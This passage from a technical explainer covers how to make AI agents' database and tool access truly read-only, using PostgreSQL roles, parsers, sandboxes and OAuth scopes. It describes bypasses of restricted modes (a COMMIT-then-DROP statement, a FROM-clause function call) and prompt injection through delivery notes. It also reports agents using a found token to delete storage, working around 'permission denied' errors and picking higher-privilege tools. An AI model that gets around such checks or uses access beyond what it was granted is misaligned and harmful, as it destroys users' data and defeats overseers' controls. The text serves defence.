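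A read-only transaction blocks much of this. PostgreSQL applies the limit to every statement in the transaction, including those inside a function, so `archive_orders` would fail when it tried to move its first row. The transaction doesn't block effects outside the tables, such as ending a session. To block those, the server needs a list of permitted functions, or a database role without the right to call the dangerous ones.

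Read-only transactions and SQL inspection therefore each block writes that the other misses. The transaction stops table changes hidden inside functions, which inspection misses. The inspector, or a prepared statement, limits the text to one statement, so it can't end the transaction early and then write. The unpatched reference server used a read-only transaction but didn't limit the text to one statement, and the ExecuteAutomation tool had only a poor check of the SQL, with no read-only transaction.

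### Parsing the whole query

The most thorough inspection uses a parser, a program that converts SQL into a tree showing each statement's type and parts. Databases also parse a query before running it. With the tree, a server can count the statements reliably and recognize that "delete" inside quotation marks is data, not a command.

The parser also finds writes inside queries that look like reads. PostgreSQL allows a query to begin with a WITH clause, which prepares intermediate results, and that clause can contain a DELETE even if the query ends with an ordinary SELECT. A check that accepts WITH and SELECT as opening words would pass this query, while a server that examines the whole parse tree would find the DELETE.

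Navigator's *MCP database servers' "read-only mode" is a string check* compares the source code of three database servers and concludes that only the one that parsed the SQL had the right design. The comparison is small and anonymous, but its conclusion is consistent with the advisories. Parsing would have caught the renamed table in ProxySQL, the second statement in `read_query` and the export command in the AWS Labs server if the rules applied to the parsed SQL were strict enough.

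Parsers can still fail in those rules. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) describes a flaw in Postgres MCP Pro, whose restricted mode parses each query and checks its functions against a list of permitted ones. The check skipped functions in one position where SQL allows them, so an attacker could call functions that read files on the database machine. Those files might contain passwords.

VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* rates the flaw 9.2 out of 10. In early December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* listed no fixed version and no reports of exploitation. Reading a file changes nothing, so the flaw did not strictly break the read-only promise, but that is little help to someone who chose the restricted mode to protect a database from an agent.

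A server can also have a parser but not use it for every safety check. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54760* describes this fault in Langroid, a framework for building agents. Langroid parsed each query to confirm that it was a SELECT, but looked for dangerous functions by matching patterns in the raw text. PostgreSQL accepts several ways of writing the same function name, and the patterns matched only some of them. Checking the names in the parsed tree, where the different spellings become identical, would have avoided the problem.

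The tree is reliable only if the server's parser reads SQL exactly as the database does. Databases have their own dialects and add new syntax over time, so a parser written for MySQL, or for an older version of PostgreSQL, may interpret a query as one harmless statement when the database interprets it differently. The safe response is to refuse anything the parser doesn't recognise, even though this means rejecting some valid queries.

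Even a perfect parser reads only the query's text. It finds the name `archive_orders` but not the code behind it, which is stored in the database. Views, which are saved queries that look like tables, have the same problem, because selecting from one may call functions that the agent's SQL never mentions. Navigator identifies a related gap in its preferred server. Some stored functions run with their creator's rights, not the caller's, so they can write even if the caller's role can't.

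A list of permitted functions restricts which ones a query can name, and a read-only transaction blocks table writes by functions the query doesn't name. But someone has to maintain the list, and each new function or view may need review. The server's author is then rebuilding part of the database's permission system outside the database, with less information than the database has.

A shop can avoid most of this work by not offering `query`. Datadog observes that in a conventional application, developers would write the SQL and let users supply only certain values. The shop's `list_orders` works the same way. The agent supplies a month, and the server passes it to PostgreSQL separately from a fixed SELECT, so PostgreSQL never treats the month as a command.

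Fixed tools are less flexible. The employee can ask for last month's orders, but she can't ask which customers bought both tea and a kettle unless a developer has anticipated the question. Datadog accepts that businesses often need more open-ended tools for agents. A shop that needs them can give everyday users the fixed tools and reserve `query` for the few people whose work requires it.

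## What does a read-only credential or sandbox guarantee?

A tool server that inspects SQL has to predict what the database will do with it. PostgreSQL instead checks the caller's rights as it runs each command, after it has worked out which tables the command touches, so odd spellings and extra semicolons make no difference. If the shop's server logs in under a role that has no right to delete orders, the deletion fails even if an attacker has hijacked the model, `query` has a false label, the chat program skips its prompt and the server's own SQL check has a flaw.

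The guarantee of a read-only credential depends on the administrator who chose the permissions and the developers who wrote the database. Either can make mistakes, but neither will follow instructions hidden in a delivery note, as an agent might.

### The orders table again

AWS, which calls a role with minimal rights "the strongest control", recommends granting only three rights for reading: CONNECT, USAGE and SELECT. The shop's administrator could set that up like this:

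```sql
CREATE ROLE shop_agent LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO shop_agent;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA sales TO shop_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON sales.orders TO shop_agent;
```

CONNECT lets the role into the database, USAGE lets it find things in the schema (a named group of tables), and SELECT lets it read one table. The tool server logs in as `shop_agent`, and the agent sends its statements:

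```
SELECT count(*) FROM sales.orders;    -- returns the count

DELETE FROM sales.orders;
ERROR:  permission denied for table orders

DROP TABLE sales.orders;
ERROR:  must be owner of table orders
```

The errors differ because PostgreSQL has no separate right to drop a table. Only the table's owner, the schema's owner and superusers can do it. The administrator should therefore create a new role instead of removing rights from the one the shop's website uses, which probably created the tables and so owns them. An owner can also grant itself any right that has been revoked. AWS also warns against using superusers or the cluster's master user, because they can read stored credentials and end other people's sessions.

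The trick that worked against Anthropic's reference server also fails here. In `COMMIT; DROP TABLE sales.orders`, `COMMIT` still ends the read-only transaction, but `DROP TABLE` fails because `shop_agent` doesn't own the table.

Katz's *Creating a Read-Only Postgres User* works through the same steps with a table of share prices. The new role can't read anything until Katz grants it access, and it still can't read tables he adds later. An administrator who forgets a grant therefore gets an error message instead of exposing a table.

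### A right compared with a default

PostgreSQL also has a setting that looks like a restriction:

```sql
ALTER ROLE shop_agent SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

Every transaction the role opens now starts as read-only, so a plain DELETE fails even if the role has permission to delete. But the setting is only a default, and according to PostgreSQL's manual, a session can override its defaults for an individual transaction. The PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane called this method "completely insecure" in a mailing-list reply, *Re: thread by Jessica Richards on read only permissions*, because the user can undo it with a simple SET. postgresqlco.nf's *default_transaction_read_only*, a guide to the setting, recommends it mainly for people who want to avoid changing data by accident.

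If the administrator had relied on this setting and left the role with the right to delete, a hijacked model could have turned the setting off with one extra statement. It couldn't get around a missing right the same way, because a role can't grant itself a right it lacks.

AWS recommends combining the three grants with read-only transactions "at the role level". It says "force" for the read-only part, which is too strong if it means this setting. The combination is still worthwhile, because the default catches some accidents that the grants allow. For example, Katz's recipe includes a right to use sequences, the counters that PostgreSQL uses to number new rows, although a role that only reads doesn't need that right. With it, `SELECT nextval('sales.orders_id_seq')` uses up an order number and leaves a gap, but PostgreSQL refuses the call in a read-only transaction.

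### Replicas, cloud policies and tokens

Katz mentions a simpler option, which is to point the reader at a read-only replica, a second database server that continuously copies changes from the main one and accepts no other writes. A session can't turn off the replica's read-only setting. The shop would pay for another machine, and the agent might see orders that are a few seconds out of date.

This kind of replica copies the roles and passwords along with the data, so the same login works on the main database. If the role can write and the tool server can reach both machines, anyone who obtains the password can connect to the main database and write to it. A replica therefore works best with a read-only role or a network rule that blocks the route to the main database.

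Cloud providers put similar limits on identities. In Amazon's cloud, an administrator attaches a policy that lists what an identity may do. If the policy allows only `s3:GetObject`, which fetches a stored file, Amazon refuses `s3:DeleteObject` no matter which program sends the request. But administrators tend to grant far more permissions than people or programs use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Those figures aren't specific to agents, but the same administrators will set up the agents' accounts.

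For web services, an OAuth token usually limits access. The user logs in and agrees to a list of named permissions, called scopes, and the service issues a token that covers them. In an example from Docker's *MCP gateway*, the command `sbx mcp auth serverx --scope read` requests a read-only token. The service decides what to grant and can refuse a scope or include one that nobody requested, so the request doesn't establish what the token can do. Docker's status command highlights any extra scopes.

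### Sandboxes on the user's machine

An operating system can enforce read-only access to files, much as a database can for tables. According to OpenAI, Codex's read-only mode uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. When a command tries to open a file for writing, the operating system blocks the attempt, whatever language the command is written in. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says any program Codex starts, such as git or a test runner, inherits the same limits.

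The mode's strictness depends on a separate approval setting. If that setting allows Codex to ask for approval, the user can permit an edit. If it is "never", Codex can only read files.

A sandbox covers only the processes started inside it, and a tool server on the user's machine is usually a separate process. Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands, but Anthropic warns that local MCP servers "run with your full access". Even if a user turns on that sandbox and blocks writes to a folder, a file-editing server connected to the same session could still overwrite the files in it. Codex has also run trusted MCP tools outside its sandbox, because they often need to reach other services.

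Users can choose what a sandbox covers. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes the sandbox runtime, a separate program that confines all of Claude Code and the servers it starts. VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* describes the `sandboxEnabled` setting, which confines one local server at a time, with a list of the folders it may change.

| Setup | What runs inside the sandbox | Are local tool servers inside? |
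|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's built-in sandbox | Shell commands | No |
| Claude Code started through the sandbox runtime | The whole program | Yes |
| VS Code's per-server sandbox | Each local server the user turns it on for | Yes, on macOS and Linux |
| Docker Sandboxes | The agent | No, they run on the host machine |

The Docker arrangement could easily mislead people, because the agent is well isolated but its tools may not be. The agent reaches them through a gateway, and Docker warns that a local server on the other side can use host files, the network and any credentials it has received.

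Sandboxes can also fail open, leaving commands unrestricted. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If the user turns it on but a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless another setting prevents this. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model can retry it outside the sandbox. A person or a second model usually reviews the retry, but in the mode that bypasses permissions, it runs without a prompt. Users who want a firm limit need to disable these retries. The sandbox runtime has a safer default. If its settings file is missing, it blocks the network and allows writes only to a few of its own folders.

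None of this protects the shop's orders if the database is on another machine, because a connected server still has whatever rights its database role grants.

### What a read-only role can still do

PostgreSQL functions normally run with the rights of the role that calls them, but a function marked SECURITY DEFINER runs with its owner's rights. GitLab's *Roles/Users grants and permission Runbook* recommends this option when someone needs to run a function that uses data they can't access.

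Suppose the shop's developer marked `archive_orders` this way. By default, PostgreSQL lets every role execute a new function, so `shop_agent` could run `SELECT sales.archive_orders()` and move old orders out of the table, although it has only the right to read. The administrator can close this gap:

```sql
REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTION sales.archive_orders() FROM PUBLIC;
```

PUBLIC means every role, so revoking the right from `shop_agent` alone would have no effect, because the role would still have it through PUBLIC. PostgreSQL's manual suggests revoking PUBLIC's right in the same transaction that creates the function, so nobody can call the function before the right is revoked.

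CYBERTEC's *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* (2019) describes a subtler attack on such functions. A user creates an object with the same name as one the function relies on, and the function, running with its owner's rights, uses the user's object instead. The remedy is to set a fixed list of schemas for the function to search. To keep a role read-only, an administrator therefore has to review the functions as well as the grants.

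The role can also change its own session settings, because SET requires no rights on any table. In Datadog Security Labs' demonstration of a time-limit attack, the shared connection closed by default only after ten idle seconds, so the disruption could last much longer on a busy server. Unless the server discards the connection after each call, one call could also turn off the read-only default for the next.

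Finally, read-only access doesn't stop an agent from leaking what it reads. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with network access can leak data that the agent can read. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* gives the example of a hijacked agent that sends out the keys used to log in to other machines, even though a sandbox protects the files from changes.

The shop can reduce this risk by granting less. PostgreSQL accepts a grant for individual columns:

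```sql
REVOKE SELECT ON sales.orders FROM shop_agent;
GRANT SELECT (id, placed_on, total) ON sales.orders TO shop_agent;
```

The agent can still report last month's sales, but it can't read the customers' addresses. It can't read the delivery notes either, so an attacker can no longer use them to plant instructions. Few other measures protect against both data leaks and hijacking of the agent.

### When the agent finds another credential

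A restricted credential limits only the requests that use it. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent used a token it had found elsewhere. The token was in a file unrelated to the task, according to a report collected by the AI Incident Database (2026). The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes PocketOS's founder, who wrote that his team had created the token to add and remove web domains. Railway, the hosting company, gave no warning that the same token could delete storage volumes.

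The agent began its search after a credential didn't work. A restricted credential produces the same kind of error, and an agent may well treat "permission denied" as a fault to repair, as Lim and Neo's models did with the locked file. It is therefore safest to leave nothing within the agent's reach that it could use to get around the restriction.

Some products limit the agent's access to credentials. Codex's cloud service makes secrets available while it installs software and removes them before the agent starts work. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the agent's virtual machine holds the user's GitHub token, and the agent gets a more limited credential. On a user's own machine, Claude Code has a setting that hides listed credential files and environment variables from sandboxed commands. The setting doesn't cover Claude's own file-reading tool, which runs outside the shell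 sandbox, so the user needs a separate permission rule for that tool.

### The confused deputy

A tool server may also act with more authority than its user has. Suppose warehouse staff at the shop can only read orders, while managers can also cancel them. For convenience, the tool server logs in to PostgreSQL with a manager's role for everyone. If a warehouse worker asks his agent to cancel an order, or the agent follows a malicious instruction in a delivery note, PostgreSQL allows the cancellation because the request arrives under the manager's role.

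Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem: a program with broad rights uses them on behalf of someone who doesn't have them. Schneider argues in *Why MCP security is different* that MCP is prone to it because the protocol does not inherently provide a server with the identity of the user who made a request. This fairly describes a local server with one shared password, but remote servers that use MCP's optional authorisation receive a token with each request and can identify the user from it.

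Model Context Protocol's security guidance uses the term for a narrower attack on servers that connect to another company's service. If such a server uses one fixed identity for all its clients, the service may have a record of a user's earlier consent and skip the consent screen. An attacker who sends the user a crafted link can then access the service as that user. The guidance requires the server to get the user's consent separately for each client application.

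MCP forbids a server from forwarding the user's own token to another service. The server must also reject any token that wasn't issued for it. Otherwise someone with a stolen token could use the server as a relay, and that service's logs would not show who had acted. The server should identify the user and use a credential that matches that user's rights. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) recommends authorising each user individually rather than sharing administrator tokens, and using separate identities for reading and writing.

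If everyone shares a role with only SELECT rights, nobody can cancel an order through the server, but the warehouse worker can still read any table that the role can read, including ones meant for managers.

### Permissions named "read"

Database roles intended to be read-only can sometimes still write. In *Grant read-only access to exactly one database amongst many*, Leggett describes a PostgreSQL user meant only to read one database, who could also create tables in it and connect to a second one. Lane's reply pointed him to the rights that PostgreSQL gives every role by default. In *Role for just read the data + avoid CREATE / ALTER / DROP*, another administrator lists about a dozen commands used to restrict a role, but the role could still create tables. This was probably because the commands revoked rights from the role itself, while it kept the right to create tables through PUBLIC.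 PostgreSQL 15 removed that right from new databases, but older ones may still have it.

Both people found the fault by trying to write to the database, which takes a minute and is the best check available. The administrator should log in as the agent's role and try to create a table, delete a row and call each function that might change something, preferably on a copy of the database.

OAuth scopes are harder to check because the service defines them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the scopes that Google publishes for 517 of its APIs. Several scopes may authorise the same operation, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. For example, Gmail's operation for fetching a message accepts either a read-only scope or one that also allows permanent deletion. A tool that only fetches messages works just as well with the broader scope, so nothing alerts the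 developer that the tool has more access than it needs.

Even an accurate read scope can allow far more than the task needs. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) notes that scopes cover a kind of operation, not the particular items a task involves, so an agent that needs one email gets a token for the whole mailbox. The paper proposes authorising the specific operation that the user's task implies, including its details. This still requires a language model to translate a description into rules once, when a service registers.

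### The case against relying on credentials alone

Many services don't offer permissions as precise as a SELECT grant. Railway's token was one example, and GitHub's `repo` permission is another. Customers of such a service have to choose between a token that allows too much and no token. Most will choose the token and again rely on the tool server and the approval prompt.

Setting up and maintaining roles also takes work. Katz calls repeating the grants for every new table "exhausting". PostgreSQL can apply them automatically, but only to tables created by a role for which somebody has configured this. Since version 14, the built-in role `pg_read_all_data` has avoided the problem by giving read access to every table, including future ones, but it would also let the shop's agent read the payroll. I suspect many administrators with a team of two and a database of forty tables would choose it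 anyway.

The most serious objection to a read-only role is that agents often need to write. An employee may look up an order, find that it was delivered to the wrong address, and ask the agent to refund it. A read-only role lets the agent look up the order safely but prevents it from issuing the refund. If refunds are common, somebody will eventually give the role write permission, and the role will probably keep it for every later lookup.

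### Switching credentials for the write

One answer is to use the read-only role for looking things up and a second credential for the change. The second role can be very narrow:

```sql
CREATE ROLE shop_refunds LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO shop_refunds;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA sales TO shop_refunds;
GRANT SELECT (id), UPDATE (refund_status) ON sales.orders TO shop_refunds;
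```

This role can find an order by its number and change its refund status. It can't delete the order or alter the price.

MCP's security guidance describes a similar approach for remote servers. The client application starts with a token for low-risk reading. When the agent first tries an operation that needs more access, the server rejects the request and specifies the missing scope, and the client sends the user through authorisation again. The user decides whether to allow the write when the agent attempts it, with some idea of what it is for.

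Two features of the guidance weaken this. First, if the server's initial request for authorisation names no scope, the client falls back to requesting every scope the server advertises, so the server can end up with a token that can write from the start. Docker's gateway never requests the full advertised set automatically, which is safer. Second, scopes accumulate. When a client requests a new scope, it should also request the ones it already had, so that it doesn't lose access. After the first write, the agent has a token that can read and write, and nothing in the process removes the write permission.

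In a session of 40 calls with one refund at call 10, using a write credential only for the refund limits wrong or malicious writes to that call. If scopes accumulate instead, the session keeps write access after the refund, so all 31 calls from call 10 onward can write.

Somebody also has to decide when to switch, and the agent is a poor choice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites tests on 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a higher-privilege tool more than 30% of the time, although a lower-privilege one would have worked. If the tool server switches whenever it receives a write, a hijacked model can trigger the switch by sending one, and the read-only role no longer protects anything that the second role can change. A person can decide instead, but each switch then interrupts them, may require another login, and adds to approval fatigue.

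A prompt injection can also have a delayed effect. The agent may read a poisoned delivery note while it has only the read-only role, and the text will still be in the conversation when the employee approves the refund. The narrow role keeps the attacker from deleting the table, but not from getting a different order refunded. To prevent that, the employee has to see the order number and amount before she approves, and the server has to apply the credential to exactly the request she approved.
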